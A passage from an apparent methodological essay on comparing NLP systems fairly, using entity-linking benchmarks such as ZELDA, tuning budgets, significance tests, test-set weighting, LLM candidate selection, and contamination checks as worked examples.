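The effect of the restrictions is easiest to see when one team enters both tracks. *Findings of the IWSLT 2024 Evaluation Campaign* (2024) reports that a team called UoM, translating spoken Maltese into English, scored 52.4 BLEU in the unconstrained track and 0.5 in the constrained one. The permitted resources were evidently too scarce for UoM to build a usable system, and since no other team entered the constrained track, it produced no ranking of methods either.

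Gowda, Gaido and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter version in *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression*. Participants had to shrink a language model without making its translations worse. In the constrained track, everyone started from Google's Gemma 3 12B and could use only public data from WMT. In the unconstrained track, they could start from any model with fewer than 20 billion parameters and use other data. The organisers ran all systems on the same type of machine.

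A team called Pare4Bit entered both tracks. The quality scores in the table come from a program that estimates translation quality without a reference translation.

| | Gemma 3 12B, uncompressed | Pare4Bit, constrained | Pare4Bit, unconstrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 4 12B |
| Size on disk (GiB) | 22.7 | 7.1 | 9.6 |
| Czech to German | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.7 |
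| English to Chinese | 77.0 | 76.4 | 79.1 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 61.5 | 60.1 | 68.2 |

The unconstrained system scores higher than the uncompressed Gemma 3 and takes up less than half the space, but the team had switched to a newer model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression. The constrained column compares versions of the same model, and there compression cut the size by two thirds with little change in quality. Gowda and colleagues therefore use the uncompressed Gemma 3 only as a reference line for the unconstrained track.

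Because the teams shared a starting point, their results also showed that some methods fail. Storing the weights with fewer bits barely lowered most teams' scores, while replacing the model's large tables of numbers with products of smaller ones lowered the Czech–German score from 56 to about 32 or less.

### The benchmarks compared

In the table below, "fixed" means the organisers prescribe the item, "offered" means they supply it but developers may use something else, and "free" means developers choose their own. A dash means the category does not apply.

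| Benchmark | Training data | Knowledge base or vocabulary | Candidates | Base model | Compute | Scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZELDA | fixed | fixed | fixed for systems that use lists | free | free | fixed |
| GERBIL | free | free | free | free | free | fixed once the user has chosen the settings |
| KILT | offered | fixed | free | free | free | fixed |
| BELB | offered | fixed | free | free | free | fixed |
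| BabyLM, text tracks | amount fixed, choice of text free since the second round | – | – | free architecture | free, but at most 10 passes over the text | fixed |
| DataComp-LM, filtering track | free within a fixed pool | – | – | fixed | fixed at each scale | fixed |
| WMT general translation 2026, constrained | offered | – | – | free under 20 billion parameters, with open weights | free | fixed |
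| WMT general translation 2026, unconstrained | offered | – | – | free | free | fixed |
| WMT compression 2026, constrained | public WMT data only | – | – | fixed | free for compression, fixed hardware for the test | fixed |
| WMT compression 2026, unconstrained | free | – | – | free under 20 billion parameters | free for compression, fixed hardware for the test | fixed |

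## What a controlled ranking can and cannot show

When two systems share their training data, entity vocabulary and scorer, comparing their scores supports a fairly narrow claim. After training on ZELDA's 95,000 paragraphs with the settings their developers chose, the elaborate version of VERBALIZED averaged 82.3 on nine test sets and FusionED averaged 78.7. Concluding that VERBALIZED is the better method requires several further assumptions, some of which fail for this pair.

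### Unequal tuning

Developers usually try many hyperparameter settings for their own system and few for the ones they compare it with. ZELDA does not limit how many settings they try for each system. Milich and Akbik did no hyperparameter search when they retrained GENRE and LUKE. Rücker and Akbik made about 300 training runs to test design choices for VERBALIZED, and scored them on ZELDA's test sets. GENRE might also have improved with 300 runs, but nobody has tested this.

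Tuning can reverse a ranking, as Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) showed in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*. They compared the LSTM, a neural network design from 1997, with two newer designs that had beaten it in published results, and tuned all three with the same automatic program. The scores below are perplexities, which roughly measure how many equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. All the models have 24 to 28 million parameters.

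| Design | Penn Treebank, earlier published score | Penn Treebank, same tuner | WikiText-2, same tuner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS (found by an automatic search) | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM went from last to first. The Recurrent Highway Network improved least, probably because its developers had already tuned it more than others had tuned the LSTM. On a third dataset, the three designs performed almost equally well.

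Good settings for one dataset can be poor for another. With the settings that suited Penn Treebank, an LSTM scored 76.3 on WikiText-2, which would have put it last. Tuning the model on WikiText-2 brought the score to 65.9. The tuning program needed thousands of trials to converge, so few groups could repeat this for every system they compare.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a cheaper remedy. Developers who try many settings already have a score for each trial, and from these they can estimate the best score that somebody with a smaller budget should expect. For a budget of n random trials, the estimate is:

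expected best score = sum over all observed scores v of v × [(share of trials at or below v)ⁿ − (share of trials below v)ⁿ]

The bracketed term is the probability that v is the highest of n draws. Suppose developers try four settings for each of two hypothetical methods. Method A scores 70, 71, 72 and 73, and Method B scores 60, 66, 72 and 78.

| Budget | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
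| 1 trial | 71.5 | 69.0 |
| 2 trials | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| 4 trials | 72.6 | 75.7 |

Method A is better for somebody who can run only one trial, and Method B is better for anybody who can run more. Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern in real systems. On a five-way sentiment task, plain logistic regression did better than a neural network when each had fewer than 10 trials, and worse when they had more. In a second comparison, the best of three ways to represent words differed between budgets of under two hours, about a day and ten days of computing.

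Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that this estimate tends to be too low, because its formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice, and derived an unbiased one. Averaging over pairs of different trials instead gives Method B an expected score of 74.0 for two trials, and the crossover in the example remains.

Unequal tuning is still a problem in newer work. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) studied optimizers, the rules that adjust a language model's parameters during training. Developers had often claimed that their new optimizers trained models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the standard one. Wen and colleagues doubled AdamW's own speed by changing only the learning rate in a recipe that many of those comparisons had used. After they tuned eleven optimizers carefully, none was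 more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

Giving every method the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair. The best weight decay setting, for example, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) recommends giving each optimizer a comparable tuning budget, because AdamW's settings may handicap a new optimizer and default settings may handicap AdamW.

A benchmark's rules can also cover tuning. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes a track of the AlgoPerf benchmark in which each training method must use a single set of hyperparameters for nine tasks. Unlike ZELDA's rules, this rewards methods that work without much adjustment.

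*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) examines how many trials are enough when searching for good settings for programs that learn to control robots or play games from recorded behaviour. Most of the improvement came in the first 25 to 50 trials, but on the robot and other continuous-control tasks, the ranking of the methods took longer to settle than the scores did. The numbers may not carry over to methods as different as those used in entity linking, but a search long enough to find a good setting for each system can evidently still be too short to rank them.

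### How much of a gap is chance

AIDA-B's 4,485 mentions are a sample of the names a system could meet in the news, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If the mentions were independent, the standard error of an accuracy p on n mentions would be:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

An accuracy of 97% on 4,485 mentions has a standard error of √(0.97 × 0.03 / 4,485), or about 0.25 points, so the true accuracy is probably within half a point of the measured one. LUKE's best score of 97.1 is 0.4 points higher than the 96.7 of Févry's system, a difference of 18 mentions. If the two scores were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 0.37 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

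But both systems answered the same mentions, and a paired test makes use of that. It ignores every mention that both systems got right or both got wrong. If b is the number that only the first system got right and c the number that only the second got right, the test computes:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

By convention, a z of about 2 or more counts as statistically significant. For LUKE and Févry's system, b − c is 18, but b and c can't be calculated from the published scores. If LUKE alone was right on 40 mentions and Févry's system alone on 22, z would be 2.3, but with 80 and 62 it would be 1.5. Determining whether the difference is significant therefore requires the systems' answers as well as their scores.

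Rücker and Akbik do publish such counts for the elaborate version of VERBALIZED, which predicts in several rounds. On AIDA-B, the later rounds corrected 97 answers and spoiled 63, a net gain of 34 mentions or about 0.8 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the gain is only 1.1 standard errors. The paired test gives a z of 34/√160, or 2.7. Across all six test sets where answers changed (357 corrected, 316 spoiled), the same test gives 1.6. The evidence that the extra rounds help is decent for AIDA-B and weak overall.

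Even the result for AIDA-B is less secure than it looks, because the test assumes that mentions are independent. AIDA-B has 231 articles with about 19 mentions each. A system that takes "Japan" for the country in the headline of a football report will probably make the same mistake with "China" and "Syria". In VERBALIZED, one inserted description can change several answers in the same article. Statisticians estimate how much this inflates the standard error with the formula:

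inflation = √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of mentions per article and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two mentions in the same article. With 19.4 mentions per article and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the standard error grows by a factor of 1.7. LUKE's standard error would be 0.43 points instead of 0.25, and the z for VERBALIZED's extra rounds would drop from 2.7 to 1.6.

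Resampling whole articles is a practical way to account for this clustering. An evaluator draws 231 articles at random, with replacement, from the 231 in the test set, computes the gap between the two systems, and repeats this at least a thousand times. The spread of the gaps reflects the clustering without requiring a guess at ρ. The spread may still be too narrow for AIDA-B, because the test stories cover only two days and several can report the same event.

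None of these calculations accounts for the randomness of training. Most neural networks start from random values and train on examples in random order, so the same method can produce a better or worse system on a second run. Melis and colleagues found that retraining gave different scores even with the same random seed (the number that fixes these choices), because the hardware did not always add numbers in the same order.

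*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured run-to-run variation for eight pretrained models on three small language tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy ranged from 0.8 to 2.7 points. Each run also used new training and test examples and repeated the hyperparameter search, so changing only the random seed would vary the scores less. Still, a one-point lead from a single run on a small dataset is very weak evidence that one system is better.

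Rücker and Akbik repeated one ZELDA experiment three times, and the average score had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. They lacked the resources to repeat runs for the full comparison, and FusionED's variation is unknown. Still, a gap of 3.6 points on the nine-set average is very unlikely to come from differences in random seeds, though the average may not be the right measure.

### Averages depend on their weights

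These are the scores behind the averages of 82.3 and 78.7.

| Test set | VERBALIZED (elaborate) | FusionED | VERBALIZED's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIDA-B | 88.2 | 80.1 | 8.1 |
| Tweets | 78.9 | 81.4 | −2.5 |
| Reddit posts | 92.2 | 93.9 | −1.7 |
| Reddit comments | 88.4 | 92.3 | −3.9 |
| WNED-CWEB | 71.5 | 73.6 | −2.1 |
| WNED-WIKI | 90.8 | 89.0 | 1.8 |
| Rare entities | 98.2 | 98.3 | −0.1 |
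| Overshadowed entities | 66.3 | 41.5 | 24.8 |
| Popular entities | 65.9 | 57.9 | 8.0 |

The published averages give each of the nine test sets equal weight, and VERBALIZED leads FusionED by 3.6 points. The last three sets come from ShadowLinks, a collection of short texts. Without them, the two systems are almost tied, with averages of 85.00 for VERBALIZED and 85.05 for FusionED.

Other weights give other answers:

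| Weighting | VERBALIZED | FusionED |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine sets equally | 82.3 | 78.7 |
| Six sets equally, without ShadowLinks | 85.0 | 85.05 |
| Every mention in the nine sets equally | 80.7 | 78.9 |
| Tweets and the two Reddit sets equally | 86.5 | 89.2 |
| AIDA-B only | 88.2 | 80.1 |

Weighting the nine sets equally is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know how a method copes with a range of difficulties, including famous namesakes. But it gives ShadowLinks a third of the weight, although it has only a tenth of the mentions. Weighting every mention equally is also unbalanced, because the web pages in WNED-CWEB then account for 41% of the result.

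A newspaper archive should look mainly at the news results and would choose VERBALIZED. A company that monitors social media would choose FusionED, unless its posts contain many more overshadowed entities than the test sets do. FusionED leads by 2.7 points on the social media sets and trails by 24.8 on overshadowed entities. In a mix of the two, VERBALIZED does better once overshadowed entities exceed about a tenth of mentions (2.7 / 27.5). Developers can estimate that share by labelling a few hundred of their own mentions, which would be more informative than the published average.

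The choice of test sets can change which method wins, even when nobody intends to favour one. Omi and colleagues drew random subsets of their 57 continuous-control datasets. In 25% of the subsets with 10 datasets and 15% of those with 20, a method other than the overall winner came first on both of their summary measures. ZELDA has nine test sets, fewer than in even the smaller subsets.

### What the fixed conditions favour

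Fixing the training data removes one difference between systems, but the amount chosen can suit some methods better than others. For example, ZELDA's small training set probably lowered LUKE's score, and the ranking might change with more data.

Experiments with optimizers show that a method's advantage can change with scale. Wen and colleagues found that the fastest optimizers trained a model with 0.1 billion parameters about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but a model with 1.2 billion only 1.1 times as fast. The ranking also depended on the amount of training text. Muon was best with smaller amounts, but Kron and Soap overtook it at eight times the usual amount of about 20 tokens per parameter. A benchmark that used only a smaller amount would have correctly ranked Muon first for that amount, but the ranking would not have held at the larger one.

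A ranking can also depend on when the systems are measured. Developers normally reduce the learning rate towards the end of training, and Wen and colleagues saw the curves of different optimizers cross several times as this happened. A comparison halfway through can therefore give a different order from one at the end. Milich and Akbik trained their systems only for as long as their computers allowed, which may have suited some systems better than others.

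In a parallel study, Semenov and colleagues ranked the optimizers AdEMAMix and Mars above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found Muon clearly faster than Mars. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment. Semenov and colleagues mostly used smaller batches, probably because they had fewer processors. Both studies controlled their comparisons but still disagreed because they fixed a condition at different values. For a benchmark like ZELDA, repeating the comparison with a tenth of the original data and with ten times the original data would show whether the ranking holds.

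FusionED and VERBALIZED also differ in that only FusionED uses ZELDA's optional candidate lists. VERBALIZED leads by 24.8 points on the overshadowed set and 8.0 on the popular one. Averaged over the nine test sets, these two leads come to 3.6 points, which is its whole overall lead. These are also the sets where the lists most often lack the gold entity. When the gold entity is on the list, FusionED picks it 73% of the time in the overshadowed set and 79% in the popular one. These figures can't be compared with VERBALIZED's 66.3 and 65.9, because the lists also remove wrong answers and the listed entities may be easier.

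The benchmark supports the claim that VERBALIZED without lists beats FusionED with ZELDA's lists. A test of which method chooses better would have to give both the same candidates. For example, FusionED could choose from the entries that VERBALIZED ranks highest, or VERBALIZED could restrict its answers to ZELDA's lists.

### The case for comparing whole systems

People who use an entity linker get its training data, vocabulary and candidate lists along with the method, so they need to know which complete system within their budget makes the fewest mistakes on their texts.

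BLINK's results can differ widely between the two kinds of comparison. Its first stage, retrained on ZELDA, averaged about 14 points lower than VERBALIZED, but the complete system as released looks quite different.

| Test set | BLINK as released | VERBALIZED (elaborate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ZELDA average | 83.2 | 82.3 |
| AIDA-B | 84.2 | 88.2 |
| Tweets | 82.4 | 78.9 |
| WNED-CWEB | 77.3 | 71.5 |
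| WNED-WIKI | 82.3 | 90.8 |
| MSNBC | 97.1 | 80.8 |
| ACE2004 | 98.4 | 85.6 |
| AQUAINT | 98.7 | 84.2 |

On MSNBC, ACE2004 and AQUAINT, BLINK is 13 to 16 points ahead. These scores somewhat exaggerate its advantage, because Rücker and Akbik had to add some of the gold labels to VERBALIZED's vocabulary after training. But a user who looked only at the controlled comparison would have dismissed BLINK, which would have been a mistake for many kinds of text.

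There is also a scientific argument for letting researchers choose their own training data. Collecting better examples or adding labels that Wikipedia's editors left out can be a scientific contribution, but a benchmark with a fixed training set doesn't measure it. Fixed data can also keep every system's performance too low for practical use.

A whole-system comparison can't show why a system scored as it did. A researcher who read BLINK's scores as proof of its two-stage design, and copied the design without the data, might get lower scores. BLINK's first stage alone lost 8.6 points with ZELDA's data and untuned settings. The most useful papers would report both a comparison that isolates the method and one that includes everything the developers can add.

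### Whether the test measures the ability it names

Even a well-controlled comparison is a poor guide if the test doesn't measure the right ability. Psychologists use "construct validity" to mean how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

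| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| A definition of the ability | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned abilities whose meaning researchers dispute, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are somewhat rough because most papers had only one main reviewer. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

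A test set can measure something other than its name suggests. A baseline that ignores context gets 99.4% of ZELDA's set of rare entities right, presumably because most of the names have only one plausible meaning. A high score on that set is therefore little evidence that a system can use context to identify a rare entity. The set of popular entities is harder than it sounds, since the same baseline gets most of it wrong.

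*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that need several tests. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Three of the systems that Milich and Akbik retrained give a small example. LUKE is first on AIDA-B, Févry's system second and GENRE third, and the order is reversed on both Reddit sets. Three systems are far too few for a proper correlation, but the reversal suggests that "disambiguation" on news and on Reddit draws on partly different abilities, such as using the other names in a text as context.

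Bean and colleagues also recommend checking whether errors have a cause other than the ability being tested. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems meant to test reasoning. A model can fail a problem because it misreads the question or multiplies wrongly. To avoid penalising arithmetic errors, they suggest accepting a mathematical expression as the answer and letting the scoring program calculate the result.

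Rücker and Akbik looked at errors on WNED-CWEB, where VERBALIZED does worse than expected, and found doubtful gold answers. The annotation links "William Pitt" to the University of Pittsburgh, while VERBALIZED predicted a person. It links "taxpayers" to the page on tax instead of the page on taxpayers, which VERBALIZED predicted, and "Rose" to the flower instead of VERBALIZED's prediction, the basketball player Derrick Rose. Rücker and Akbik consider VERBALIZED's answers more accurate, but they don't say how common such cases are, so it is unclear how much of FusionED's 2.1-point lead on that set reflects better disambiguation.

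## Language models with undisclosed training data

ZELDA standardises the text from which a system learns to link names, but not the text on which its language model trained beforehand. This already made it harder to compare GENRE with FusionED, whose language models had trained on different text. The problem is much larger now that many systems use models whose developers do not publish their training data. ZELDA's training set has about 50 million tokens (95,000 paragraphs of 527 tokens). DataComp-LM's best-known model trained on 2.6 trillion, about 50,000 times as many, and commercial models probably use more. Their training data almost certainly includes Wikipedia and may include the test sets, most of which have been on the web for years with their answers.

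A comparison can easily overlook the data a language model was trained on. *Contextual Augmentation for Entity Linking using Large Language Models* trains a small T5 model with the same setup as competing systems and no additional datasets. But before T5 chooses the knowledge base entries, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 expands the names, for example from "Angelina" to "Angelina Jolie". Working out which Angelina a sentence refers to is most of the task, and Llama 3 does it with the help of training text that the comparison doesn't account for.

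### A language model picks from sixteen candidates

Polat and colleagues separated the search for candidates from the final choice. In their framework, RAISED, a retriever finds 16 entries for each mention. A language model then receives the text, the mention and the 16 titles and descriptions, and answers with the number of one entry or "None of the candidates". The team tried three retrievers:

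- Wikipedia's own search, with only the mention as the query.
- BM25, a standard search formula that ranks entries by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The query includes some of the surrounding text, and the entries come from ZELDA's candidate lists.
- The elaborate version of VERBALIZED, used only to find candidates.

They combined each retriever with four language models that had no further training. The scores are averages over ZELDA's nine test sets.

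| Retriever | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3-32B | Mistral-Small-24B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia search | 81.8 | 82.2 | 81.0 | 78.8 |
| BM25 | 85.0 | 86.3 | 84.5 | 82.6 |
| VERBALIZED | 87.5 | 88.5 | 86.1 | 86.6 |

Changing the retriever shifts the average score by 5 to 8 points, while changing the model shifts it by 2 to 4. A paper that reported only "GPT-5.4-mini on ZELDA" would therefore leave out the retriever, which affects the score more than the model does.

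Wikipedia search does worse than BM25 partly because it covers the whole encyclopedia, including disambiguation pages, while BM25 returns only entries that ZELDA lists. Polat and colleagues' figures for how often Wikipedia search finds the gold entity are inconsistent. Their comparison of retrievers gives 93.3% of mentions, more than BM25's 90.4%, but their analysis of missing entities implies 87.9%. If the lower figure is right, BM25 finds the gold entity more often, and its higher score is much less surprising.

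They also examined 30 AIDA mentions on which the combinations disagreed, and some of the names also appear in the football report. For "Asian Cup", the gold entity is the 1996 edition, but GPT-5.4-mini chose the page on the tournament in general. Like earlier, smaller models, it also had difficulty telling countries from teams, and repeatedly linked "England" to the country in match reports even when the team was on the candidate list.

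### What the new record compares

Polat and colleagues report a score of 86.3 on ZELDA for BM25 with GPT-5.4-mini, which they present as a new best, four points above VERBALIZED. The two systems were tested on the same data and scored the same way, but they differ in most other respects.

| | BM25 with GPT-5.4-mini | VERBALIZED (elaborate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ZELDA average | 86.3 | 82.3 |
| Language model | GPT-5.4-mini | BERT |
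| That model's training text | undisclosed | described by Google |
| Training on ZELDA's data | none | 2.6 million mentions |
| Candidates | 16 entries from BM25 | the whole vocabulary |

Polat and colleagues call the BM25 version "training-free". The user does not have to train anything, but GPT-5.4-mini was trained on an unknown amount of text. None of ZELDA's controls on training data applies to the new record. If outside data is allowed, the strongest competitor is BLINK as released, which was trained on 9 million Wikipedia examples and averages 83.2 on the same test sets. The new record is about three points higher.

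The candidates also differ from those of earlier systems. Polat and colleagues consider BM25 directly comparable with the systems that Milich and Akbik tested, because it uses ZELDA's candidate dictionary. But BM25 searches the entries for matching words, whereas the earlier systems looked up the list for each name. On the overshadowed set, BM25's 16 entries include the gold entity for 84.0% of mentions, compared with 56.7% for ZELDA's own lists. GPT-5.4-mini scores 74.8 there, which GENRE and FusionED could not have reached with the lists they had. On WNED-WIKI, BM25 is at a disadvantage, with 77.4% against 98.8%. (VERBALIZED uses no lists, so this does not affect the comparison with it.)

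The new system's four-point lead over VERBALIZED is also uneven. More than half of it comes from the set of popular entities, where the new system is 20.9 points ahead. On WNED-WIKI, the new system is 15.3 points behind.

A better comparison gives both methods the same candidates. In Polat and colleagues' rerun, VERBALIZED ranked the right entry first for 82.0% of mentions. When GPT-5.4-mini chose from VERBALIZED's top 16, the score rose to 88.5%. This is good evidence that the language model chooses better than VERBALIZED does. The result is useful to anyone who needs names linked, but it doesn't show why the model does better. The model may be better at using context, may have trained on more text about these entities, or may have trained on the answers. All four language models beat VERBALIZED with these candidates, so the gain does not depend on one company's data, although all four could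 have trained on the same public web pages.

The comparison of retrievers is more reliable, because the same model makes the choice each time. With GPT-5.4-mini, using the trained retriever instead of BM25 raises the average score by 2.2 points. Polat and colleagues call the benefit modest, which is fair for the average, but it is 13.5 points on WNED-WIKI and 9.0 on overshadowed entities. On the two Reddit sets, BM25 is about four points better.

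The order of the two retrievers even depends on how the scorer treats "None of the candidates". The usual in-KB score counts this answer as an error. Polat and colleagues also calculated a score that counts it as correct when the gold entity is missing from the 16 candidates, and there BM25 leads VERBALIZED by 90.7 to 90.1. BM25 misses the gold entity about twice as often (9.6% of mentions against 4.9%), so the model has more chances to get credit for answering "none". Noullet, Ourgani and colleagues point out in *AGNUS LLM* (2025) that if the retriever never found the right entry, a model could get a perfect score by always answering "none". Such a score is useful for measuring whether a model rejects a list that lacks the gold entity, but not for comparing retrievers.

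### When the language model changes too

New methods are often tested with a newer language model, which makes it hard to tell how much of a gain comes from the method. *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking* presents DeepEL, in which a language model describes each mention and BLINK uses the description to help find candidates. The language model then picks among the candidates and checks its answers against each other. DeepEL averages 82.5 on ten test sets, 2.6 points more than the earlier ChatEL, but the choice of language model has an effect several times larger than this difference.

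| Version of DeepEL | Average F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B | 70.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.0 |
| GPT-4 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4, without the descriptions | 79.9 |
| GPT-4, without the final check | 81.5 |

The last two rows are better evidence for the method because they keep GPT-4 and remove one step at a time. The descriptions add 2.6 points and the check adds 1 point. With GPT-3.5, the full method scores below BLINK alone, which averages 77.0.

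A stronger model can still score lower on some tests. In *Leveraging the Power of Large Language Models in Entity Linking*, Li, Galimov and colleagues (2025) used two Anthropic models to link every mention, with candidates supplied by ReFinED. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than the smaller Claude 3 Haiku on AIDA (85.8 against 79.6) but lower on AQUAINT (83.2 against 87.4).

On WNED-WIKI, ReFinED on its own scored 86.0, higher than either Claude model. Li and colleagues attribute this to ReFinED's training on the full English Wikipedia. That could be right even though the Claude models almost certainly trained on Wikipedia too, because ReFinED trained on the links themselves as examples of the task, whereas a language model may have processed the articles as plain text. Outsiders can only guess what Claude trained on, since its training data, unlike ReFinED's, is undisclosed.

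### The order of the candidates

A language model processes a candidate list from top to bottom, and the order can affect its answer. Noullet and colleagues shuffled the candidates for AIDA ten times and recorded the F1 of three small open models.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.6 | 73.0 | 13.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.5 | 43.7 | 11.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.6 | 72.8 | 15.2 |

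These ranges come from an unusual method that picks the candidate whose wording the model is most confident in. When Mistral generated its answer as text, which is the usual method, two runs on AIDA scored 83.3 and 86.5, and the average difference over five datasets was 3.7 points. Two runs probably understate the full range, but in a normal setup order is likely to change scores by a few points rather than fifteen. A difference of a few points is as large as the improvement many papers claim for a new method.

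Their system, AGNUS, removes the effect of candidate order in two steps. It gives all candidates the same starting position in the text, and it blocks the model from using one candidate while processing another. Its scores were the same in all ten shuffles and close to the unmodified model's average. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it doesn't work for commercial models available only through an interface. For those, an evaluator can shuffle the candidates several times and report the average and range of the scores. Polat and colleagues report no such test for their 16 candidates.

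### Looking for test articles in the training text

Contamination means that a model's training data contains test items or close copies of them. It can be hard to spot. In its review of earlier work, *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that a search for identical strings misses paraphrased test items and datasets derived from a benchmark. Information about held-out data can also leak through the scores if developers test on it repeatedly.

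Developers can search the data they hold for overlap with test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, using full task descriptions to look for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This is about as careful as such checks get, but it covers only those 1,535 tasks. A team that starts from another company's model cannot search the text that model was originally trained on.

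Outsiders have to infer contamination from the model's answers. Noullet and colleagues did this by having another language model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrite a copy of AIDA, replacing each name and the entry it links to with different ones that fit the context. "Mika", a racing driver, might become "Ayrton Senna". A model that had memorised AIDA should do worse on the rewritten articles, while one that relies on context should do about as well.

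They first looked at the models' confidence in the original answers, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p over the tokens)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each token. A low perplexity means that the model gives the wording a high probability, possibly because it was trained on the same text. Mistral did worst when answering by confidence alone, so they judged it the least contaminated of their models. They then ran it on the rewritten articles. The table adds two older linkers, Babelfy and WAT, which do not use large language models.

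| System | AIDA | Rewritten AIDA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, answering by confidence | 38.2 | 22.8 |
| Mistral, answering normally | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Babelfy | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| WAT | 69.9 | 86.4 |

Noullet and colleagues take the 15.4-point drop in the first row as evidence that their models may be contaminated. The second row is evidence against this, since Mistral loses almost nothing when it answers normally, which is also how it got the scores they compare with other systems.

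Neither row settles the question, because the rewriting changed how difficult the articles are. Babelfy gains 8 points and WAT gains 16, presumably because the new names are often easier. Noullet and colleagues give the example of "Mika", a lone first name that became the full name of a famous driver. If the rewritten articles are easier, a contaminated model could lose the advantage of memorisation, gain as much from the clearer names, and end up with the same score. The drop in the first row has other possible causes. For example, a rewritten news story describes events that never happened, so a model could assign its names a low probability even if it had not trained on AIDA.

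The rewritten data also contain errors. Two researchers checked 222 of the 888 articles, found wrong or overly ambiguous names in 32, and replaced each of those articles with another version. At the same rate, nearly a hundred of the unchecked articles would have similar faults. Noullet and colleagues say that such problems "put into question the validity" of using synthetic data for evaluation, and they offer the dataset mainly as a diagnostic tool. They report scores on the rewritten data only for Mistral, not for the two models with higher confidence, which by their reasoning would be more likely to be contaminated.

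A more convincing test would include a language model with published training data that is known not to contain AIDA. The evaluator could compare how much the rewriting changes the scores of this model and the suspected model. A much larger drop for the suspected model would be hard to explain by difficulty alone.

### Training on the test task

A model can gain an unfair lead without training on any test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about the tests during training, such as adding exercises in the same format or choosing training text by how much it improves benchmark scores. They regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, whereas contamination breaks the rules of testing. The practice resembles fine-tuning on the AIDA training articles,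 except that a reader of the AIDA papers can usually find out which systems were fine-tuned.

They tested 56 base models (models without further training to follow instructions), with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Newer models should score higher simply because many of them used more computation, so they fitted this equation to the results:

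accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

C is the computation used in training, r is the score from guessing, and c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The cutoff is November 2023 because developers began to report adding task-like material to their training text around then. The number of interest is θ, the average lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation.

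The newer models led the older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on the same examples of each task, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. These were not the test questions. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and both leads shrank to half a point, too little to distinguish from zero.

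To check this explanation, they took older models and fine-tuned only some of them on the task. This produced artificial leads of 9 and 22 points, similar to the real ones. The leads disappeared when all the models were given the same further training.

They also have evidence that memorised questions are not the main cause. A multiple-choice test can list all the answers and ask for a letter. In the "cloze" format, the model never receives the list, and the evaluator uses the model's probabilities to calculate which answer is the most likely continuation of the question. The questions are the same in both formats.

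| Test | Lead of newer models, cloze | Lead, multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | about 1 | 7 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | about 0 | 12 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | about 1 | 11 |

Newer models lead only in multiple choice. If they had memorised the questions, they should lead in both formats, so they have probably become better at handling multiple choice without knowing more of the answers. This result does not rule out contamination in individual models.

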